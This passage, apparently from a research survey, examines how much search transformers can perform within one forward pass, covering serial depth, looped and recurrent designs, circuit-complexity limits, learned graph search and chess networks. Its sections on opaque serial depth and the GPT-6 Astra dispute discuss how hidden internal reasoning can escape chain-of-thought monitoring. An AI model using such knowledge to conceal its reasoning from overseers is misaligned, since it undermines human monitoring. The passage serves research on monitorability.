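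Later work has narrowed the range. Fahrbach, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam (2018), in *Submodular Maximization with Nearly Optimal Approximation, Adaptivity and Query Complexity*, got arbitrarily close to the greedy algorithm's 63% in a number of rounds proportional to log n, so most of the greedy algorithm's k rounds are unnecessary. But *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* proves that the last small improvements towards 63% require many more rounds. Its proof also uses an onion, but one that can have more layers because they shrink more slowly.

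### Problems where one round does well

One round is weak in the sensor problem largely because the number of sites is limited. If ten good sites are hidden among a million, ten random sites will almost certainly miss them all. A random set does much better when there is no size limit and the function can fall as well as rise when an element is added. For example, if a solver has to divide people into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups, a random division separates each pair of friends half the time. *Universal set families for maximization of nonnegative submodular and XOS functions* (Chekuri, Ueltzen and Vondrák, 2026) explains that, for any submodular function that is never negative, a random set achieves at least a quarter of the best value on average.

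*Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (Adamczyk, Ueltzen and Vondrák, 2026) proves that the solver doesn't need randomness. For any small margin ε, it constructs a list of sets whose length is a fixed power of n. For every function, at least one of these sets achieves 1/4 − ε of the best value, so a one-shot solver can score the whole list and take the highest. No list of polynomial length can guarantee more than a quarter, while a solver that uses about 1/ε rounds can guarantee 1/2 − ε. Since no method with polynomially many evaluations can guarantee more than a half, feedback can at most double the guarantee in this problem.

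The number of rounds also depends on how much each answer reveals. A club might want the largest committee it can form, with a limit on how many members may come from each of several groups. The solver knows neither the groups nor the limits, but it can ask about any set of members. If each answer gives the size of the largest permitted committee within that set, one round is enough. The solver puts the members in any order, asks about the first one, the first two and so on, all at once, and keeps each member whose addition raises the size. *Efficient Matroid Intersection via a Batch-Update Auction Algorithm* (2024) uses this method for a broader class of problems.

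If each question only tests whether a whole set is permitted, the answers give much less information. Once adding a member makes a set forbidden, every longer set that contains it is forbidden too. Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1988), in *The complexity of parallel search*, proved that problems of this kind need at least about n^(1/3) rounds, even with polynomially many questions in each. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *An Õ(n^{3/7}) Round Parallel Algorithm for Matroid Bases*, found a method that takes about n^(3/7) rounds. For a million members, these powers are 100 and roughly 370, leaving out logarithmic factors.

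### When guidance matters

Letting earlier scores guide later options makes a large difference when there are too many options to score in one round and the scores carry information about unscored options. A network that can score all 27 lines of the puzzle in one round would gain nothing from a second. Guidance also helps little on a shuffled list, however long, because the score of one entry carries little information about the others.

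It is harder to judge how much a trained network could gain. The theorems assume a solver that knows nothing about the particular function before its first evaluation, and their guarantees hold even for the worst function. A chess network's first scores may already reflect what it learned from many positions in training, and the more accurate those scores are, the less a later round can add.

The results leave open what "search" should mean. Brânzei and colleagues use it for any number of rounds, including one, which fits the inclusive view. A defender of the strict view can reply that the number of comparisons falls from 999,999 to 1,998 only with the second round, and that this reduction justifies giving search a separate name.

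The number of rounds can also understate serial depth. Balkanski and Singer can ignore the solver's own calculations because the evaluations they have in mind, such as biological simulations or questions put to people online, take far longer. Inside a network, the solver's calculations use up layers too, so a single round may take several layers.

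## How many sequential steps fit into one forward pass?

Information in a forward pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits the length of any chain of dependent steps. A layer here means an attention sublayer followed by a multilayer perceptron.

A longer text doesn't allow more sequential steps in one forward pass. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the only information a layer can read about earlier tokens is what lower layers computed. Each step from one token to a later one therefore also goes up a layer, so a path through a 60-layer network can make at most 60 such steps, even if the text has 100,000 tokens.

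Each layer applies the same weights at every token position, so the network can run one scoring routine at many positions at once. To run the routine again on the results, the network usually needs a second copy in a higher layer. It has to learn that copy separately during training, since changing the weights in layer 12 doesn't change those in layer 30.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, because they wanted something more exact than the number of layers, partly because people disagree about what a layer is. Some would count a normalization step as one, and an attention layer does more in sequence than a simple linear one. Circuit depth is the number of elementary operations on the longest path from input to output. Each operation combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a function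 to one.

Adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up, because many of the additions can happen at the same time. Eight numbers become four sums, then two, then one, in three steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply a function. The second takes four, because each unit also adds four numbers, which takes two more steps. The output takes three, so the total depth is nine.

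Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition refers to the shallowest one. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so researchers write down a circuit that does what the network does and report its depth as an upper bound.

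Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that avoids every interpretable intermediate result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the tokens of a written chain of thought as interpretable, but not the network's internal states. A standard language model writes a token after every forward pass, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass, however long its chain of thought is. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

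Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since made the definition more specific. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a model's outputs as a readable break in the chain under three conditions:

- the model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images;
- its developers have not added other kinds of output there;
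- they have not changed the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data.

Developers can check these conditions before training starts. But if a model's written reasoning turned into gibberish during later training, its depth would stay the same, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

Sheffield and colleagues also allow a broader set of elementary operations. Any function that turns two 32-bit values into one counts as a single step, so one step can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and transform the sum. By this count, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the earlier bound of 4,490. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if the steps are counted the same way.

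### Where the steps come from

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers that the network keeps for each token, and S is the number of tokens in the text. Most of the steps come from long sums. An attention head, for example, compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one, and then adds up information from all of them according to how well they match.

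| Operation in one layer | How many numbers it adds up | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing queries and keys | d | ⌈log₂ d⌉ |
| Comparing a query with a key | about 128 | 7 |
| Gathering information from the text | S | ⌈log₂ S⌉ |
| Combining the heads' results | d | ⌈log₂ d⌉ |
| First half of the multilayer perceptron | d | ⌈log₂ d⌉ |
| Second half of the multilayer perceptron | 4d | ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 2 |
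| Scaling, normalization and other small operations | – | about 8 |

The 17 in the formula is the sum of the 7, the 2 and the 8. This total applies to typical proportions, with heads that work on about 128 numbers and a multilayer perceptron four times as wide as d.

If a network with 60 layers and d = 8,192 processes a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, since 8,192 is 2^13 and 131,072 is 2^17. The whole pass takes 60 × 86 = 5,160 steps. Doubling the length of the text would add 60 steps, doubling d would add 240, and doubling the number of layers would add 5,160.

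### From steps to rounds of search

One round of search uses many elementary operations, so a depth of 5,160 allows fewer than 5,160 rounds. In this network, computing a score from a candidate's 8,192 numbers takes about 13 steps of addition, and finding the highest of 27 scores takes another five. If the candidates are at different token positions, attention has to bring their scores together before the network can compare them. Building new candidates from the highest-scoring one takes further steps.

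If scoring, comparing and building take one layer each, a 60-layer network would have room for 20 rounds, just enough for the binary search among a million places described in the previous section. The 15-layer version of Leela would have room for five. Three layers per round is only an assumption, and a network also needs some layers to process its input and prepare its output. Still, the realistic number of rounds is in the tens at most.

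The network may also use much less than its full depth. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) notes that many transformer layers typically contribute very little. It estimates how many layers matter by turning the internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next token and finding where that prediction gets close to the final one. The depth formula doesn't account for this because it depends only on the network's design, so it gives the same figure before and after training. It also doesn't show which problems need more steps than a network has, which complexity theory addresses.

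### Slow growth in depth

Sheffield and colleagues found that depth closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models. None of the ones that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. Companies don't publish the depth of their closed models, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any exceeded 34,000.

Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of a model's active parameters, those it uses for each token. A model with 16 times as many active parameters is therefore only about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Vegesna and Dahal report a similar pattern, with leading models having around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier.

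Two models have much more depth per layer than the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a procedure that repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. The procedure runs twice in each of the 61 layers and adds 100 steps each time, for a total of 12,200. Sheffield and colleagues regard this high count as a flaw in their measure, because the procedure has no learned parameters and handles too few numbers to do serious reasoning.

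The other exception, Kimi-K3, uses a form of attention that carries a running state from token to token. A mathematically equivalent calculation runs mostly in parallel, so the depth grows only moderately, even though the running state looks like a chain as long as the text. Sheffield and colleagues take this increase more seriously, though they think the same depth would be more concerning if it came from stacking layers.

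The slow growth reflects developers' choices, which could change. Developers have mostly lengthened chains of computation by having models write more reasoning, which leaves the depth of each pass unchanged. Vegesna and Dahal argue for much deeper networks instead. At a fixed width, their language models kept improving up to 128 layers, although each was trained on only a billion tokens. They project that greater depth would make training 3.1 times as efficient at 10^26 operations, but they extrapolate this from a gain of 1.6 times at 10^20, a millionth of that scale.

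### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, or one with recurrent depth, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token, so a routine learned once can run repeatedly on its own results. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped language model that did much better on reasoning tasks when it ran more loops. The model, which the paper calls a proof of concept, has 3.5 billion parameters. It can use as much computation as a model with 50 billion, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a later paper on looped models. The later paper also notes that every loop takes additional time and, in standard implementations, additional memory.

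*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model from Geiping and colleagues averaged 32 loops in training and could run 64 afterwards. Later looped models have used fewer, such as four in Ouro and two in Loopie. The post's figures come from a literature survey that an AI model compiled. Inkling 2 Mini, a 2026 model from Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times per token, according to *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

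Looping doesn't have to make a network deeper than its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues note that a developer could replace a 120-layer model with 60 layers run twice and get about the same depth. But adding loops is easier than adding layers because it requires no new weights.

### Feeding internal states back

Another way to lift the cap is to carry a network's internal state from one token to the next. In a standard transformer, the only thing that returns to the lowest layer is the token the model has just written. If the vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, as Gemma 3's does, one token conveys at most 18 bits. Wang and colleagues also return the state of the top layer, a list of numbers that can hold far more. They combine the two as

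input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e),

where h is the previous top-layer state, e is the list of numbers that represents the new token, W_H and W_G are learned tables of weights, and σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. The token thus acts as a set of dials that control how much of each part of the state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token, and a result that the model never wrote down can go through all the layers again.

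Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, their best version solved 73.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A standard model trained on the same number of tokens solved 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens solved 70.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the new design, because its best version used 1.5 times as much computation per training token and processed each question twice before answering.

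Before the instruction training, the models also often wrote shorter reasoning when they used feedback, which fits the idea that they were doing more of the reasoning internally. But neither result shows that they performed longer chains of dependent steps, since a richer summary of the previous token could help even if the models never built on it repeatedly.

Xiong and colleagues gave every layer access to deeper results from the previous token. In preliminary tests, they fed back the state from one layer at a time. The seventh of eight layers worked best in one model and the eighth of ten in another, though they ran each test only once. They suggest that the top layer was not the best source because it may be specialised for predicting the next token and hold less of the intermediate computation.

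Whether feedback adds depth to these designs depends on whether the count includes chains that pass through written tokens. Wang and colleagues include them and write that feedback adds no depth asymptotically, because producing T tokens with L layers takes a number of steps proportional to T × L with or without it. Sheffield and colleagues stop counting at each written token and say feedback could increase depth enormously, because it allows an unbroken internal chain to run alongside the text.

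For the 60-layer network above, the Redwood measure gives roughly these figures:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 5,160 |
| All layers run four times per token | 20,640 |
| Top-layer state fed back over 1,000 tokens | 5.16 million |

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Safety researchers worried that more of its reasoning would be hidden. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

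OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later. A week after the first report, Raschka (2026) still described the architecture as rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

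If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra is far below the depths that feedback between tokens would allow. A looped model still writes its chain of thought, and 32 layers run twice allow about as many hidden steps as 64 layers run once. The LessWrong post includes a guess that Astra runs three or four loops. But Pachocki's statement gives Astra's depth only as a ratio to GPT-4's, which is not public. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as those models.

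Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra's depth were adjustable and OpenAI had merely set it low. He asked whether OpenAI could run the model at a much greater depth with little or no extra training, and whether that would make it more capable. Geiping and colleagues showed with their model that adjustable depth is possible. However, the survey in the LessWrong post mentions looped models that become unpredictable when they run more loops than they did in training.

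Greenblatt also wanted to know whether Astra could do an unusual amount in a single pass. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than earlier models'. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, though greater depth could be a significant part of it. According to a Chinese translation of the article on Wallstreetcn, Raschka doubts this and argues that a more capable model writes less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

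In their November 2026 paper, Sheffield and colleagues still relied on Pachocki's September statement for Astra's depth. OpenAI does not appear to have published Astra's number of layers or loops, or any depth figure for its successor, GPT-6.2.

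## Which kinds of search can a few layers carry out?

If each round of search takes three layers, a 60-layer network can run at most 20 rounds. However, a search that takes hundreds of steps on one processor may need only a few rounds in a network, because the network can do much of the work in parallel. For example, a program that follows a route one road at a time needs 100 steps to cover 100 roads, while a network can work out many short stretches at once and join them into the full route in seven rounds. Complexity theory helps identify which searches allow such shortcuts.

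### Threshold circuits

Theorists compare transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least k of them are 1, or whether at most k are. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth, the length of the longest chain of gates, stays fixed as the input length n grows, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

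A threshold circuit can add n short numbers in a fixed number of steps, whatever n is, instead of the ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps that two-input operations take.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. The proof assumes that the transformer's numbers have a length in bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. For a text of 131,072 tokens, log₂ n is 17, so the assumption is reasonable for real networks, which use 16 or 32 bits. Attention mostly compares and adds numbers, which a threshold circuit can do in a fixed number of steps. The multilayer perceptron works on one position at a time, and so few bits describe each position that a circuit of polynomial size could store the result for every possible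 input. Each layer therefore needs only a fixed depth, and so does a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a program with very little memory can write out the right circuit for each input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any practical network uses.

One-shot scoring suits these circuits well. To find the best of 27 scored lines, a circuit can compare all 351 pairs at once and pick the line that wins all its comparisons. With 1,000 lines it makes 499,500 comparisons but takes no more steps. A transformer can do this with a single attention head that puts nearly all its weight on the highest score. The scores still have to be easy to compute, because if judging a chess position takes ten layers, a network can't choose between positions in two layers.

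### Which limits have proofs

If a problem lies outside TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of every length. Most of the limits that researchers cite depend on an unproved assumption about TC⁰:

| Problem | What the limit assumes |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a route connects two points | TC⁰ leaves out some problem that needs only logarithmic memory |
| Working out the output of a given circuit | TC⁰ leaves out some problem solvable in polynomial time |
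| Deciding whether a logical formula can be true | TC⁰ leaves out some problem in NP, whose solutions are easy to check |
| General planning | Nothing unproved |

The planning problem asks whether any sequence of actions leads from a starting state to a goal, given a list of actions and their effects. Tom Bylander showed in 1991 that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. A computer needs only logarithmic memory to simulate the circuits that Merrill and Sabharwal describe, and it can provably solve more problems with polynomial memory. So no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every planning problem in one pass. But the hardest cases can require exponentially long plans, so we can infer little from this limit about whether a transformer can look a few moves ahead.

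*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves another limit without assumptions. The task is to apply L functions in turn, each to the result of the one before. A network with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length, but one extra layer makes the task exponentially easier. The proof covers language-model transformers, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, and uses functions that take two inputs each. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), it appeared to be an open question whether a similar bound holds for simply following a chain of facts.

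The main assumptions remained unproved in 2026. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as widely believed but unproven. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to log n. In March, *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved on a decade-old lower bound, but only for circuits two gates deep. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) noted that nobody had strong bounds even for depth three.

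Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about circuits that add and multiply numbers. Threshold circuits work on bits, so the proof doesn't settle which problems lie outside TC⁰.

All these limits apply to exact solutions and sufficiently long inputs. They don't give the size of the largest problem that a particular 60-layer network can solve, but they help show whether more width or depth would increase that size.

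### Extra width and extra depth

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) compares looping and padding, two ways to give a network more computation without adding weights. Padding adds blank tokens to the input, which gives the network more positions to compute at in parallel.

A slightly idealised transformer, whose attention heads look only at the best-matching positions, can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed depth and a polynomial number of blank tokens. If it also repeats a block of layers about log n times, it can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, where the circuit's depth may grow in proportion to log n. Theorists expect TC¹ to be larger than TC⁰. If so, extra depth lets the transformer solve problems that it can't solve by adding any polynomial number of blank tokens. A transformer that writes only about log n tokens of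 reasoning still can't get beyond TC⁰, so written reasoning has to be longer than that to help.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested the difference in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). They trained transformers to read a series of shuffles of five objects and give the overall result after each one. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a network can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For each network size, they recorded the longest series on which the best training run was still 95% accurate.

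With the width fixed at 512, handling a series of shuffles twice as long took about 4.8 more layers. With the depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width extended the series by only about seven shuffles. On these trends, a six-layer network of width 512 can handle about 23 shuffles. Doubling its width would raise this to about 30, while quadrupling its depth instead would raise it to about 310. To reach 310 with six layers, the network would need a width in the hundreds of trillions.

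### Joining short paths into long ones

Route-finding allows the same shortcut. Suppose there are nine places, numbered 0 to 8, with a one-way road from each to the next. A network must decide whether a route leads from place 0 to place 8. Exploring one road at a time takes eight steps.

Each round of Merrill and Sabharwal's method uses two layers to join two paths of up to r roads into a path of up to 2r. In the first layer, a blank token for every triple of places (i, k, j) checks whether the network has already recorded a path from i to k and another from k to j. In the second, a token for every pair (i, j) checks whether the first layer found both paths for any middle place k.

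| Layers used for joining | Longest path known | Farthest place known to be reachable from 0 | Connected pairs known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 road | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 roads | 2 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 roads | 4 | 26 |
| 6 | 8 roads | 8 | 36 |

The last round joins the path from 0 to 4 with the path from 4 to 8. The network found the second path in the previous round, before it had found any route from 0 to 4. Building paths this way saves rounds but takes much more computation. The route from 0 to 8 needs only seven joins, yet the network checks all 729 triples in every round.

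For n places, the full construction uses 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, 18 of them for preparing the input and reading off the answer. Judged by depth alone, a 32-layer network can therefore handle 128 places, and an 80-layer network about 2.1 billion. The method also needs n³ blank tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 places, so a text of 131,072 tokens has room for only about 50 places.

A much faster method seems unlikely. According to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), every known protocol of a standard parallel type needs about log n rounds to find connections in sparse graphs. Researchers now conjecture that this holds for all such protocols, and they build other results on that conjecture.

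### When later steps depend on earlier ones

Joining works because the road from 4 to 5 exists however the traveller reached 4. Some score-guided procedures can use the same shortcut. In the 27-line puzzle, one solver expanded only the best option at each level, which took nine evaluations in three rounds. A network could instead find the best continuation of every partial line at once, then join these choices into a path. It would reach the same line, worth 8, after one round of scoring. But it would have to build and score all 39 partial and complete lines, so guidance would no longer reduce the number of evaluations, which was the reason to use it.

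This shortcut fails when a choice depends on the whole history of the search. A depth-first search follows one branch as far as it can, then backs up and tries the next, without entering any place twice. Suppose branches A and B both lead to C. If the search takes A first, it visits C then and skips it later when exploring B. The network can't compute the tour of branch B in advance without knowing which places the search will already have visited. With N places, there are up to 2^N possible sets of visited places, far too many to prepare for each one.

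John Reif proved in 1985 that depth-first search in a fixed order is P-complete, meaning that it is as hard to speed up with parallel processors as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer can't solve P-complete problems, even if its depth grows as a power of the logarithm of the input length, unless parallel processors can greatly speed up every polynomial-time problem (NC = P). The difficulty lies in reproducing the order of the visits, though. To find out only whether the search will reach its target, the network can ignore the order and join short paths into longer ones.

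Game trees are harder to shorten than routes because the opponent also chooses. A network can join two stretches of a route by finding one midpoint that works. In a game, the player needs only one good move at each turn, but that move must work against every reply. The network therefore can't summarise the first half of a game as a list of reachable positions. It would have to represent which combinations of wins and losses at the halfway point are good enough, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of positions.

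If the input lists the whole tree, the network can start from the final positions and work backwards, one move per round. The four-ply chess tree from earlier has 1.5 million lines but needs only four rounds. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies similar trees, whose levels alternate between "all of these" and "any of these". It shows that deeper trees need deeper threshold circuits if the circuits never use negation, but leaves open whether the same is true for TC⁰ in general.

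The problem becomes harder if different lines of play can lead to the same position, as in chess. A list of positions then works like a circuit, with "any" gates for the player's moves and "all" gates for the opponent's. Evaluating a circuit is P-complete.

| Search | How the number of layers grows with the input |
|---|---|
| Score a fixed list and take the best | Stays fixed |
| Decide whether a route exists | In proportion to log n |
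| Follow the best-scoring option from each listed place | In proportion to log n |
| Evaluate a fully listed game tree | In proportion to the number of plies |
| Evaluate a listed game whose lines can share positions | Faster than any power of log n, unless NC = P |
| Reproduce a depth-first search in a fixed order | Faster than any power of log n, unless NC = P |

In a game like chess, a network may run out of width long before it runs out of layers. Looking ten plies ahead with 35 moves per position gives about 2.8 quadrillion lines. Methods such as alpha-beta skip most of them, but they must score some lines first to determine which others to skip.

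### Look-ahead that doubles with each layer

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) combine depth-first search with path doubling. Their input lists every road, and the network writes down each move before choosing the next. This text records which places the search has visited, so the network doesn't have to recompute them in every pass.

Two layers are enough to choose a valid next move. The first copies information from each token to the next, so a single position holds both ends of a road. In the second, one attention head finds the places that the current one leads to and cancels those already visited, while the other head finds the place to return to if the search is stuck. An unvisited place always scores higher than the place to return to, so the network turns back only when nothing new is left. Ma and Sojoudi proved, without any assumption about TC⁰,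 that with a single layer, heads × width × precision would have to grow with N². Two layers need only about N log N.

Extra layers let the network look ahead before each move. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can look

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead. Three layers give two steps, five give five, and ten give 129. The first layer again prepares the list of roads. The second records what is reachable within one step of the places at either end of each road. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance. In a ten-layer network, seven doublings extend it to 128 steps. The last layer checks whether the target is that close to any unvisited neighbour, and the move to the neighbour adds one more step.

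Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 34 layers for a graph with 130 places, the smallest graph that can contain a path of 129 steps. Ma and Sojoudi use fewer layers because their network is wider. The list of numbers at each token grows with the number of places, so one token can store a whole set of reachable places. Their construction also lets every token use information from later tokens, which standard language models don't allow.

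The look-ahead tests only whether a neighbour leads to the target within range. If two neighbours pass, the network takes whichever comes first in a fixed order, even if the other is much closer to the target. The test measures distance in the original graph, so it can favour a neighbour whose only route to the target passes through nodes the search has already used. Taking 129 steps on a listed graph is also very different from making 129 moves in chess, where the network would have to build the positions from the rules.

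### What training finds

Ma and Sojoudi's formula shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Their proof that training works covers only the two-layer version without look-ahead, and for that version they fix the first layer and part of the second in advance and carefully design the training examples. In an experiment with 16 places, the model eventually learned to choose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations, which came from 300 random graphs.

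Earlier researchers trained all the layers of small networks and then examined what the networks had learned. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on trees of 16 nodes. The model received a shuffled list of a tree's connections and had to write the path from the root to a chosen leaf. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

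The model found the path mostly by working backwards from the leaf towards the root. Its first layer combined the two ends of each connection, and each of the remaining five could climb one level. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output from a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. For paths of up to five steps, the model performed nearly as well as before.

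On longer paths, the model also climbed from other nodes at the same time. It stored these partial paths at token positions it no longer needed for anything else, and later joined them to the path from the leaf. Replacing the stored paths had no effect when the leaf was up to four steps away and very little at five, but at longer distances it changed the predictions considerably. The detailed analysis covered only inputs that listed the tree from the leaves upwards, though other orders seemed to produce similar mechanisms.

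Trees make this task easier because every node except the root has exactly one parent, so a model that climbs from the leaf never has to choose a direction. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used graphs in which paths can split and rejoin. Their six-layer model had to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal, and its input could describe up to 41 nodes.

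The training examples made a large difference. Most ordinary random graphs needed only one or two steps of look-ahead, and a model trained on them did badly on examples that needed five. A model trained on an even mix of look-ahead distances was almost perfect. When Saparov and colleagues limited training to distances up to 12, the model also handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

They then changed individual attention weights to find which mattered, and traced how information moved through the model. For almost every example, they found a form of path doubling. Each point's position stored a set of reachable points, and later layers merged these sets. The model often merged smaller sets than it could have, probably because it had more layers than the task required.

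In eight-layer models, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 points, models with more parameters didn't reliably need less training to find a solution. Letting the model write intermediate steps reduced the number of layers required, but the model still did poorly on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training probably wouldn't produce robust search, though they left open whether much larger models, a gradual curriculum or looped transformers might help.

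Later work has concentrated on the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that transformers trained without written steps learn a correct method for connectivity only from the right data. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* finds that its models could learn to follow chains of facts within a single pass, but they needed a great deal of data, and longer chains took more layers.

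Writing the steps down makes the task much easier for a shallow network. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a single-layer transformer can find paths in trees this way. To find a path from the root to a goal, it writes the path backwards from the goal and then reverses it. Brinkmann and colleagues' model had to work out much of its path before writing the first step.

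### Expansion without scores

Brinkmann's and Saparov's networks both expanded without guidance. In the tree model, the next node was always the parent of the previous node. In the graph model, each node's set grew by merging with other sets, whether or not the merge brought it closer to the goal. On the strict view, both networks count as searching only if search doesn't require scores to guide expansion.

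When a path was too long for its main method, the tree model used something like a score. It identified the current node's children and raised the probability of those that weren't leaves, since a leaf other than the goal is a dead end. This one-shot scoring affected which child the model wrote down, but not which paths it built in that pass.

Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead is closer to guidance because its result determines where the search goes next. Within one pass, however, the network expands every set of reachable places regardless of any score. The result affects later expansion only after the network has written its move, so the guided part of the search happens in the generated text.

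These experiments are weak evidence about whether training can produce score-guided expansion inside a single pass, because learning it would have helped little on these tasks. The graphs were small enough to explore from every node at once, and no node had a value of its own that could indicate which direction was promising.

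## What do chess networks do in a single pass?

Unlike the graph tasks, chess has far more lines of play than a network can build, and its positions differ in value, so a score can indicate which lines are worth expanding. A chess network could therefore gain a lot from score-guided expansion. Researchers have looked for signs of search in several ways. Their results may show several candidates, scores, steps that build on earlier steps, or scores that determine what the network expands next. Only the last would satisfy the strictest view of search.

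### Playing "without search"

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to play chess. They took 10 million human games and ran Stockfish, a strong engine that does search, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Their main network takes in a board and one legal move and predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. To choose a move, a short program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times on an average board, and plays

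move = argmax of Q(board, a) over all legal moves a,

where Q is the predicted chance of winning.

This is one-shot scoring, but ordinary code outside the network compares the scores and picks the highest. Each pass scores a single move, and no information carries over between passes. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that needs only one pass. It takes in the board and gives a probability for every possible move.

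The paper first appeared under the title *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. It uses "search" in a narrow sense, to mean exploring future positions during play. On the inclusive view, the title is wrong about the whole program, since the program scores every option and picks the best. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report from the team behind Leela, also uses the narrow sense when it credits this network with grandmaster strength "without search". Neither paper makes a claim about what happens within a pass. The first paper's later title, with "amortized planning", fits the work better, because Stockfish searched in advance and training stored an approximation of the results in the weights.

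The same usage covers programs that look one move ahead. Ruoss and colleagues compared three ways of choosing moves with Leela's network. They measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a player 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

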